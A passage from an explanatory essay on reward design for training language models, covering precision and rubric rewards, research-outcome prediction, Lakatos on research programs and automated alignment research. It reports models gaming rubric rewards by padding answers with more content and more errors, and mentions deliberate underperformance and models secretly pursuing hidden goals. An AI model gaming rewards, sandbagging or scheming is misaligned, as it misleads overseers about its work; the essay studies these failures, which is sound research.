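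Despite being more accurate and more detailed, the answers from the model trained on precision won only 43.5% of their comparisons. The researchers attribute this to some of the facts having little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail as well made the answers even more precise and more detailed, but they won even fewer comparisons.

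The relevance bonus fixed most of this and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. It compares each answer with a single answer from the original model. The bonus is the same whether the new answer is slightly better or far better, so it can't push the model toward the best answer it could give. Models made all of these judgments, and no people checked the results.

### A reproduction with much smaller gains

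Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five methods for making models more accurate, including this one. None of the published results held up in full. For the method of Chen and colleagues, the figures before and after training were:

| | Published | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
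| Precision on factual instructions | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| Supported claims per biography | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| Supported claims per instruction | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

On average, precision rose about a tenth as much as in the original, and detail fell instead of rising. But the reproduction used only a tenth of the original training, and it trained a small set of added weights. Its first run left out the relevance bonus by mistake, although a second run with the bonus gave similar results. The different starting figures suggest that the two teams' measurements aren't fully comparable.

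The reward stayed flat throughout the reproduction, so the model had barely begun to learn the behavior it was meant to reward. The drop in detail is therefore poor evidence that a precision reward makes models say less. Amatya and colleagues treat the run as a test of the smaller training budget, not of the method. The run shows that the published gains don't appear quickly or under all conditions, but not whether an independent run at full scale would reproduce them.

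Biographies received a higher reward when they contained more claims that were true but irrelevant, because the relevance bonus was small compared with the reward for precision. Yet the short training run hardly changed how common such claims were. Their share of supported claims fell from about 12% to 11% on biographies and rose from 20% to 25% on factual instructions. These figures are probably too high, because two of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with only 55% of the automatic decisions to call a claim irrelevant.

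The results for FAITH, another of the five methods, show that precision can mean little on its own. FAITH trained a model on short answers to factual questions, and the model then wrote biographies with an average of 0.6 claims. Their precision was 37.4%, the highest of any model in the comparison. The untrained model's biographies had a precision of 35.1% but contained an average of 12 supported claims, compared with 0.4 for FAITH.

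## Rewards that tell excellent outputs from acceptable ones

An answer can be precise without containing what the user needed. Developers can list the needed content in a rubric and reward the model for each criterion it meets. If criterion $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $s_i$ is 1 when a grading model finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

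An answer that meets criteria worth 18 of 20 points earns a reward of 0.9. Unlike a reward that only penalizes defects, this one can increase when the model adds useful content, but two answers that meet the same criteria still get the same reward.

### Why strong answers tie

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A user describes a girl with repeated pain near the inner corner of her eye, chills and double vision, and asks for the likely diagnosis, which is a dangerous blood clot in a vein behind the eyes. The first rubric had nine criteria, such as naming the clot and calling it an emergency. Two answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 18 out of 20, both losing two points for omitting a medical disclaimer. But only one mentioned the urgent scan that doctors need to confirm the diagnosis.

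A model wrote this rubric from the question alone. Criteria written that way tend to cover the basics, which strong answers nearly always include.

*RuACT* (2026) reports that when a small model trained on medical questions, every sampled answer met a given criterion in 35.69% of cases, and none did in 25.19%. A criterion that every answer meets adds the same amount to every reward, so it has no effect on GRPO's updates, whatever its weight. Yet when a separate model graded how well the answers met such criteria on a scale from 0 to 1, its grades differed between answers in 71% of cases. No human experts checked the grades, so some of those differences may be noise.

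One fix is to move half of the criterion's weight to finer criteria that some of the current answers meet and others don't. This alone slightly raised the average score on four medical and scientific benchmarks, from 56.5% to 57.3%. The finer criteria also have to track quality. They raised the rewards' agreement with an independent judge from 57.7% to 60.8%, but agreement fell to 53.6% when the researchers shuffled the verdicts on them.

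### Why mistakes about the best outputs cost the most

Zhang and colleagues argue that ties and mistakes in the rewards matter most among the best outputs, even though all of those outputs are good. Training with a KL penalty multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the outputs with the highest rewards gain the most.

Their theorem measures an output's true quality by its rank among the starting model's outputs, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Let $q(u)$ be the true quality of the outputs that receive a reward of $u$. After training, the average quality is

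$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

This is also the chance that the trained model's answer beats one from the starting model. The exponential term gives most of the weight to outputs with high rewards. When $\beta$ is 0.1, outputs in the top tenth by reward carry 63% of the weight, while the bottom half carries less than 1%. The theorem also shows that the KL divergence depends only on $\beta$. A bad reward therefore moves the model as far from its starting point as a perfect one does, but improves its outputs less.

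Zhang and colleagues plotted what happens when a reward ranks some outputs correctly and puts the rest in exactly the wrong order. They found that ranking only the best 10% correctly comes close to the optimum at a moderate KL divergence. The formula gives these averages:

| KL divergence | Perfect ranking | Only the best 10% ranked correctly | Only the best 10% ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
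| 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 2.9 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 3.6 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Which mistakes do more damage depends on how far training goes. In the first row, mistakes about ordinary outputs do far more damage than mistakes about the best ones. By the third row this has reversed, and further training with a reward that misranks the best outputs makes the model slightly worse.

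The theorem assumes that true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Replacing values with ranks achieves this, but it hides the differences that matter most for opportunity cost. An output at the 99.9th percentile counts as barely better than one at the 99th, even if it is worth four times as much. When a few outputs are worth far more than the rest, misranking them loses more value than the table suggests.

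The theorem also assumes that the rewards have the same even distribution as true quality, which rules out ties. Rubric rewards break this assumption. If a reward ranked everything else correctly but gave the best 10% the same score, average quality could not rise above 0.95, however long training went on. Because the theorem assumes that the reward depends only on true quality, it can't describe a reward that favors the longer of two equally good answers.

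The formula describes the policy training would reach if it found the exact optimum. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study the path training takes, using a simplified model of a policy. They prove that wrong rewards have a negligible effect when they apply to outputs the starting model almost never writes, because rare outputs contribute little to each update. So scoring Plan B correctly would achieve little if the model hardly ever writes plans like it.

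They also prove that training can lead a policy to produce mediocre outputs and keep it producing them for an arbitrarily long time. If a model writes plans like Plan A much more often than plans like Plan B, giving Plan A a lower reward than it deserves could speed up learning.

### Writing criteria from the best known answers

To separate the best answers, Zhang and colleagues start with a rubric that GPT-4.1 writes from the question alone. They then collect answers from stronger models and repeat four steps:

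1. Score every answer with the current rubric.
2. Take the two answers with the highest scores.
3. Ask GPT-4.1 what distinguishes them.
4. Have it add or rewrite criteria to capture the difference.

In the diagnosis example, the new rubric includes the urgent scan, and the two answers that had tied now earn 25 and 22 points out of 27.

The researchers tested the rubrics by training Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, with GRPO. GPT-4.1 then compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a version of the same model that its developers had already trained to reason. The trained model won this share of the comparisons:

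| Rubric used in training | General | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 5.2% | 10.8% | 5.8% |
| First rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of great answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four pairs of great answers | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four pairs from 16 leading models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

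The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Better answers and more pairs both helped, but drawing on 16 models added only 0.7 to 3 points. In longer training runs, results stayed high much longer with rubrics refined over several rounds with varied answers. With the first rubric, or one refined with a single pair, results peaked early and then fell quickly.

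GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues chose this so that disagreements between two models wouldn't obscure the effect of the example answers. But some of the gain may come from matching GPT-4.1's preferences. Scores also rose on two benchmarks with criteria written by experts, from 0.300 to 0.351 in health and from 0.269 to 0.302 in finance. This is better evidence, although those benchmarks also use rubrics and may have the same weaknesses.

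The refined rubrics were still poor at ranking strong answers. On pairs of answers by Qwen3-8B, the first rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, and the two rubrics refined with four pairs agreed 47.9% and 49.2%. These figures count ties as wrong, so they don't show whether the refinement mostly broke ties or also corrected rankings. On weaker answers, agreement rose from 66.2% to almost 70%.

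A rubric that separates weak answers well may not work well for strong ones. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) proves, under a statistical model of grading, that when criteria differ, no fixed set of points is optimal at every level of quality. *GenRubric* (2026) describes training a model to write rubrics, with a higher reward for criteria that only some answers meet.

### Rewards for including things

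The refined rubrics mostly reward an answer for containing something, which can make answers longer without making them better. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from a widely used collection in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%.

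They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with these rubrics. Three leading models then compared its answers with the original model's. When they used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
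| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose. For a given question, answers that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect was no higher. This is what you would expect if the model made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these correlations don't prove that the balance of the rubrics caused the decline.

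*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the cause is adding up criteria. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for telling a patient to seek emergency care and 1 point for each of nine useful extras. An answer with every extra but no mention of emergency care earns 9 of 12 points, while one with the emergency advice and three extras earns only 6.

The researchers checked for this incentive before training by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. After training, the model's score on the kind of rubric it had trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that doctors had written to test whether an answer gets the main decision right. When a user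 wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case.

Changing how the criteria combine recovered part of the loss. Grouping the criteria without rewording them, and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group, raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Having the grader read the whole list and give one overall score raised it to 36.7. Forcing the model to write answers 42% shorter raised it only to 27.1, so length alone did not explain the loss. None of these changes brought the score close to the untrained model's 54.1.

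A comparable measure of appropriateness also fell in science and dialogue, but it rose by 16 points in writing, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Better criteria may help where appropriateness fell. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes instructions for rubric writers to check whether each part of an answer advances the task, rather than merely checking off what the answer mentions.

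### Charging for unnecessary sentences

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines the ordinary rubric reward with a penalty for padding. It treats the rubric reward as recall, the share of the wanted content that an answer contains. Its precision measure is stricter than the share of true claims, because it counts a sentence only if the sentence is both correct and necessary.

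To decide which sentences are necessary, a grading model matches each sentence to the criteria it helps to meet. Each criterion is worth one credit, split equally among its sentences, so five sentences that make the same point get a fifth of a credit each. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit across all the criteria reaches a minimum set by the grader. In a test on 40 answers, removing the sentences with the least credit hardly lowered recall until about 40% of the sentences were gone.

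If $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, the simplest version of the reward is

$$\frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose an answer has ten sentences, of which five are correct and necessary, and it meets 60% of the rubric. Its reward is about 0.55. Adding ten sentences of padding would cut precision from 50% to 25% and the reward to 0.35. Adding instead one good sentence that meets another 10% of the rubric would raise the reward to 0.61.

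The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model that Mahmoud and colleagues had used. GPT-5.4 graded the answers to medical questions and compared them with the original model's:

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length in characters | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | |
| Rubric only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Rubric with criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% |
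| Preference over the original model's answer | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| Precision and recall | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

With the rubric alone as the reward, the model answered a question about coughs and allergies, signed off with "Stay well!", and then started answering again, several times. With the combined reward, it kept most of the gain in recall and wrote much less. A version of the combined reward that gives recall more weight matched the rubric alone at 35.8% recall, with 49.0% precision. On science questions, the combined reward won 61.5% of comparisons and the rubric alone won 38.6%.

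Adding criteria such as "necessary" and "factually correct" to the ordinary rubric hardly helped. The model trained with them won only 4.3% of its comparisons, perhaps because it could offset points lost on these criteria by meeting others. The combined reward makes such offsetting harder because it stays low whenever precision or recall is low.

However, much of the improvement in the last column doesn't require the new formula, since just asking a grader which of two answers was better produced nearly as many wins. With a different judging prompt, the combined reward led by 4 points on one set of medical questions and trailed by 0.8 on another, but its advantage in recall is clearer.

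### Between padding and caution

Suppose an extra sentence has a chance $p$ of earning $a$ points by meeting a criterion, and a chance $d$ of losing $b$ points for a defect. Training favors adding the sentence when

$$pa > db$$

If the reward doesn't penalize defects, the model pads its output, because adding any sentence that might meet a criterion raises its expected reward. If the reward only penalizes defects and gives no credit for useful content, the model leaves such sentences out, because they can only lower its reward.

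In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the untrained model scored about twice as high as the trained model on the doctors' criteria by giving conservative answers that failed most of the requirements in the ordinary rubrics. Overconfident answers can also score well when the honest answer is that nobody knows. In an example from *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), an answer that gave a definite probability without evidence earned 64 more points than the honest answer.

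A developer who uses both rewards and penalties must decide how much useful content makes up for one defect. For the reports in which a true claim was worth 1 to the user and a false one was worth $-4$, setting $a$ to 1 and $b$ to 4 would match the user's interests. There are no such figures for research plans, and a single idea may be worth more than the rest of the plan.

### Answers better than any the rubric's author has seen

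Rubric writers often work from a model answer. The instructions for writing science rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) include a reference answer, described as "the ideal answer". *RubricHub* (2026), which describes the collection used in the padding experiments, includes instructions for criteria that penalize answers worse than the reference answer. Can a rubric built this way give a higher score to an answer that is better than its examples?

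A new answer can outscore every example if it combines strengths that no single example had. Both answers in the diagnosis example lacked a disclaimer, so an answer with all the strengths of the first one and a disclaimer would earn 27 points and beat them both. But the rubric gives no points for anything outside its criteria, so an answer that met every criterion and also contained a much better idea would tie with one that lacked the idea.

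A better answer that takes a different approach could even lose. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists it as a fault when a rubric requires a specific tool or method although others would work. Suppose the laboratory wrote its criteria by comparing plans like Plan A, and the criteria included a suitable statistical test and a large enough control group. Plan B fails both. In the four-step procedure, it would probably never reach the top two, so GPT-4.1 would never compare it with Plan A or write a criterion that reflects its value. Comparing some pairs regardless of their scores would give Plan B a chance, if the judge could recognize its value.

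The penalty for unnecessary sentences adds to the problem, because Ryu and colleagues count a sentence as necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion. A valuable idea that the rubric's author hadn't thought of therefore counts as padding and lowers the reward.

Criteria that measure a result on a scale with no upper limit avoid this ceiling. A rubric that required a correct way to multiply 4×4 matrices with at most 49 multiplications would have given full marks to both Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's. A reward that rose with every multiplication saved would have given AlphaEvolve's a higher score, even though nobody had seen such a method when the reward was written. This works because anyone can count the multiplications as soon as a method exists, whereas the value of a research plan usually becomes clear only after someone has carried it out.

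The experiments so far don't test how much the ceiling matters. Zhang and colleagues took their examples from leading models and trained a much smaller one, which still lost more than half of its comparisons with Qwen3-8B. It could have improved a lot before its answers surpassed those examples. Testing the ceiling would require training a strong model on criteria drawn from answers worse than its own best, then checking whether its best answers became more common.

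## Comparing research programs before their results are in

A research plan is usually one step in a research program, a series of projects that develop the same ideas. A poor choice of program can waste years instead of months and is harder to detect than a poor choice of plan.

Much of a program's value comes from later results, including those of other researchers who build on it. The laboratory also sees only how its own choice turned out. If it spends five years on a program that starts with Plan A, nobody may ever try the program that starts with Plan B, so the value of the second program stays unknown even after the five years. Every paper the laboratory publishes may be correct even if the second program would have been more valuable.

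Suppose the laboratory's program produces ten sound papers worth 1 each, while the rival program would have produced eight failures and two papers worth 15 and 25. Reviewers reading the ten papers as they came out would have no reason to reject any of them, yet the laboratory would have produced 30 less than it could have with the rival program. Comparing each paper with other possible next papers in the same program wouldn't reveal the loss either, just as swapping items one at a time didn't lead the traveler to the best way to pack the bag.

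Whole fields can make this kind of mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Physicists widely accepted it in the 19th century despite a lack of evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

### Judging a program by its rivals

The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists should expose their theories to severe tests and abandon the ones that fail. Imre Lakatos, also a philosopher, thought a single failed test was not enough reason to abandon a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls his alternative a radical revision of Popper's way of separating science from non-science.

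Lakatos described research programs in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) and in a longer essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970). A program has a hard core of ideas that its members don't give up, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravity. Other assumptions, such as how many planets there are, form a "protective belt" around the core. When an observation contradicts a prediction, the members revise the belt and keep the core, so no single observation can refute the program.

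Lakatos therefore judged programs by how they change over time. A program is progressive if its revisions predict new facts and at least some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if its revisions only explain away known failures. A degenerating program can continue for decades without anyone refuting it. Scientists have good reason to leave it when a rival explains everything it got right and predicts more.

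One of Lakatos's examples closely resembles Plan B. In 1913, Niels Bohr proposed that electrons circle the nucleus without giving off light, which contradicted the accepted theory of electromagnetism. A reviewer looking for defects would have found this serious one at once. But Bohr's program explained the known colors of light that hydrogen emits, and it correctly showed that some other colors attributed to hydrogen came from helium. Lakatos concluded that a program can progress on inconsistent foundations, and that critics should treat young programs leniently.

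Paul Feyerabend objected in the same 1970 volume that these standards don't determine what a scientist should do. A degenerating program may recover, so its members can always decide to wait longer. A time limit would resolve this, but any limit would be arbitrary. Lakatos later accepted that scientists may reasonably stay with a degenerating program if they are honest about its record. He added that journals may reasonably reject its papers and funders may decline to pay for it.

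That reply is some help to a funder, who has to stop paying at some point and can at least compare the programs' recent results. It is less help to a laboratory choosing between Plan A and Plan B, because neither has a record yet. Lakatos's comparison also requires that somebody has pursued the rival, so a laboratory choosing before the work starts needs a prediction instead.

### Predicting which idea will work

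Some tests of how well models judge research ideas measure how well they detect defects. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labeled with reviewers' soundness scores. Plan A would score well on soundness, but Plan B might not.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a model can predict experimental results, which are closer to value. The model is given descriptions of two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and predicts which one scored better on most of the benchmarks that researchers used to compare them. The correct answer comes from experiments that somebody has already run, so it doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion.

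The researchers took pairs of ideas from conference papers and trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 of them. Before answering, their system also searches for earlier papers on related ideas and summarizes them. They evaluated it on 1,585 newer published pairs, on 45 of those pairs that experts also judged, and on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas:

| Test set | Pairs | Trained system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
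| Published ideas | 1,585 | 77.0% | 51.9% for GPT-4.1 without the training |
| Published ideas about language models | 45 | 64.4% | 48.9% for a majority of five experts |
| Unpublished ideas, each against an existing method | 33 | 63.6% | 50% for a coin toss |

Other leading models of the time, including o3, did about as well as the untrained GPT-4.1, a level the researchers describe as no better than guessing. That description may slightly understate the models' ability. The researchers asked about each pair of ideas twice, in a different order, and counted the answer as wrong if it changed. A model that guessed independently each time would score only 25%. If GPT-4.1 changed its answer on a fifth of the pairs, for example, it was right on about 65% of the rest.

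The 25 experts worked on language models, and most had published on the topic they judged. They spent about nine minutes on each pair. Picking the best expert on each topic after seeing the results raises the human score to 60.0%, only two pairs fewer than the system got right. With 45 pairs, the system's lead over the best experts means little, though its lead over the majority is larger. The more useful finding is probably that experts who judged quickly did no better than chance.

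The unpublished ideas were the hardest test, because the system couldn't have seen any discussion of them. Language models had written half of them and human experts the other half. Other researchers then spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system was right about 21 of the 33 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. If most of the new ideas failed, a system could also do better than chance by always favoring the existing method.

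Wen and colleagues checked whether the system relied on superficial features. They had a model suggest hundreds of these, such as more complicated mathematics, and kept 289 that applied to enough pairs. The system was right 81.3% of the time on average when a feature pointed to the winning idea and 68.5% when it didn't. It seems to use some of these features, but most of its accuracy doesn't depend on any one of them.

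### What a 63.6% predictor is worth

Suppose the laboratory used this system to choose between Plan A, worth 10, and Plan B, worth 40. If the system picks Plan B with probability $p$, the expected value of its choice is

$$40p + 10(1-p) = 10 + 30p$$

| Way of choosing | Chance of picking Plan B | Expected value | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting defects | 0% | 10 | 30 |
| Tossing a coin | 50% | 25 | 15 |
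| Predictor, at its accuracy on unpublished ideas | 63.6% | 29 | 11 |
| Predictor, at its accuracy on published ideas | 77.0% | 33 | 7 |
| Perfect judgment | 100% | 40 | 0 |

Choosing with the system instead of a coin toss would remove about a quarter of the regret. The gain is modest, but a prediction takes very little effort compared with 103 hours of expert work. Even a coin toss does far better than counting defects, which always leads to Plan A.

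The calculation assumes that the system is equally accurate however far apart the plans are. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, give some evidence about this. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which list the scores of different methods on a benchmark. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by about one, two or three standard deviations, so every pair had a fairly clear winner.

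They also asked about each pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if it changed with the order, so random guessing would score 25%. Untrained models with 8 billion parameters scored between 20% and 30%. After training on the pairs, one of them scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5. The trained model was right on 70.9% of the pairs one standard deviation apart and about 85% of those further apart. GPT-5 did no better when the pairs were further apart.

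This suggests that training helps most with large differences, the ones that matter for opportunity cost. But the pairs all came from language research. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the same model scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. Some of the drop may be due to smaller differences within pairs, because this set included pairs of any difficulty. On pairs that Wen and colleagues built, another version of the model scored 67.5%.

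Mule and colleagues also trained models to explain their predictions, but the explanations weren't always informative. In one version, the explanations got shorter during training until the model gave reasons such as an idea being "more recent", even when the descriptions contained no dates. If a laboratory asked this model to compare its plans, the model might correctly choose Plan B but give a useless reason.

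All of these experiments use ideas that somebody tried, so they don't show how well the predictors would judge ideas that everyone passed over. A much better program is most likely to have gone unnoticed among those ideas. The experiments also measure success by benchmark scores, but one program could reliably improve a benchmark for years while another opened up a new field that had no benchmark.

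### Training on what other researchers cite

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried to capture a broader kind of value. They trained a judge model to predict, from the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period, which received more citations. They used about 720,000 training pairs drawn from 2.1 million papers. The best version was right 82.7% of the time, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6%, and did about as well on papers published after its training period.

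They then used a smaller version of this judge to train a second model that reads a paper and proposes a follow-up idea. The model writes a group of $G$ ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is its win rate:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{number of other ideas that idea } i \text{ beats}}{G - 1}$$

If the judge ranks four ideas consistently, their rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. In group-relative training, the advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The ideas get different rewards even if none has a defect, so training doesn't stall as it does when every flawless output gets the same reward.

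However, as with any ranking, the best idea in a poor group still earns the top score. Training can raise the standard over time, because each improvement makes the next group harder to beat, but the judge only sees ideas that the model already writes.

Three leading models preferred the trained model's ideas to those it had written before training in 81.5% of comparisons. Much of this improvement didn't depend on citations, since the new ideas still won 73.0% of comparisons when the researchers used an untrained judge to give the rewards. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the results don't show whether they would have worked.

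Citations also reflect what a field has chosen to work on. If most researchers in a field work on programs like Plan A, a paper that helps with Plan A will be cited more than one that starts a better program. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers receive few citations at first and become influential much later.

Researchers may disagree about what is worth pursuing. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven quantum-algorithm researchers to compare research directions. Some disagreed about which direction in a pair was better, for instance because one valued a new concept and another valued broad usefulness. A model trained on the average of their choices might satisfy neither researcher. Such disagreement matters less for Plans A and B, because the example values both on one scale, but real laboratories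 have to decide what counts as value before they can estimate regret.

### What a field did next and what it should have done

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared models with whole research communities. They gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computer science through 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then measured how closely the proposals matched papers that human researchers published between January and August 2026.

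The 2026 papers don't match one another very closely either, so the researchers used the overlap among them as the human level. On average, the proposals reached about 26% of that level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. They matched human papers much more often on the problem than on the method. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals increased the matches only slightly, which also suggests that more attempts by the same model may not produce the missing alternative.

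A low match doesn't by itself mean a proposal is bad. If someone had run the same test on 19th-century physics, proposals about the aether would have matched the next year's papers very well. In the laboratory's case, if the whole field pursues programs like Plan A, a model that proposes Plan A scores well and one that proposes Plan B scores badly. The test treats what the community did as the right answer, although regret depends on the best thing it could have done.

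Zhong and colleagues recognized this and asked whether unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities. Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. The average scores out of 100 were:

| | Presentation | Expected success | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 papers | 62.5 | 70.7 | 49.5 |
| Proposals that matched a paper | 58.7 | 54.2 | 39.2 |
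| Proposals that matched no paper | 57.6 | 46.6 | 37.9 |

The researchers conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker rather than overlooked. This is probably true of most of them, but the average is poor evidence of whether any was exceptional. Only 48 unmatched proposals went to review, and one like Plan B would hardly change the average. The reviewers also rated how likely each idea was to succeed, a judgment that Wen and colleagues' experts got right only about half the time. The papers also had an advantage, since researchers are more likely to publish ideas that worked.

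Matching human ideas wasn't a reliable sign of quality either. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model tested, had the most matches, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5. So a proposal can resemble what the field does next and still be poor. Training a model to maximize matches could make its proposals more conventional without making them better.

### Automated alignment research

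Several AI companies hope to use AI systems for alignment research, which aims to make AI do what people intend. The systems would then choose and carry out research programs whose value is especially hard to judge.

Experts often disagree about which alignment projects are promising. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers rated model-written research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Before discussion, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only ratings that people felt strongly confident about.

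The final test used 92 pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points out of five. Researchers agree with each other on such pairs an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60%, and most models were close to chance. With so few pairs, each figure could be off by about ten points. Because the test measures agreement with experts, a model that correctly favored a proposal whose value the experts had missed would lose a point.

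Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could mislead people even if the systems aren't trying to sabotage it. They expect hidden errors in individual papers, and they warn that people could also combine correct papers badly.

They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't secretly pursuing a hidden goal. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the results are independent, the odds of scheming fall to

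$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

which is a chance of about 0.1%. But if all ten papers depend on the same assumption and so amount to one piece of evidence, the odds are only 1 to 2, a chance of about 33%. A reviewer could check each paper carefully and find nothing wrong with it.

This mistake produces false confidence, whereas Plan A's problem is low value, and reviewing papers one at a time misses both. The same program can have both problems, because if ten papers depend on one assumption, the effort spent on nine of them could have gone to testing something else. Steering research well includes asking whether the whole collection is broad enough, which reviewers can't judge from any single paper.

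Scientists often recover from such mistakes because later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues warn that alignment researchers may not get this chance, since people might deploy a dangerous system before discovering the mistake. This makes Feyerabend's objection to Lakatos more pressing, because the harm from waiting to see which program does better could go far beyond a few years of lost work.

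They suggest testing AI systems on research projects that finished after the systems' training data ends. A system could receive the notes from a partly finished project and continue it, and evaluators could compare its work with what the human researchers did, whose results are already known. But like IdeaTaste, this test would compare the system with the direction people chose, and there may be a better direction that they never tried.

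### Research with a score and research without one

How serious this is depends on the type of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes "number-go-up" research from "conceptual research". In the first, the main question is whether a clear measurement improved. In the second, neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle much, so people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. "Normal science", such as biology and physics, falls between the two because researchers can test hypotheses but still have to judge which results matter.

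The distinction depends on how people can evaluate the research, not on how much original thinking it takes. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions. Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research resembles normal science, and he is fairly optimistic about automating it because people have a good record of evaluating such work. Automated researchers could then run many experiments on how to evaluate the conceptual part of alignment research.

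Me-too research is a problem even in normal science because of its opportunity cost. An experiment can show that a hypothesis is correct without showing that it was the most useful one to test. Similarly, an AI system's weak result doesn't show whether the system tried its best, because deliberate underperformance would look the same as an honest attempt.

The AI company Anthropic has tried automating research that has a score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, including deception and flattering users by agreeing with them. Five agents worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared the results. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible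 improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{maximum} - \text{baseline}}$$

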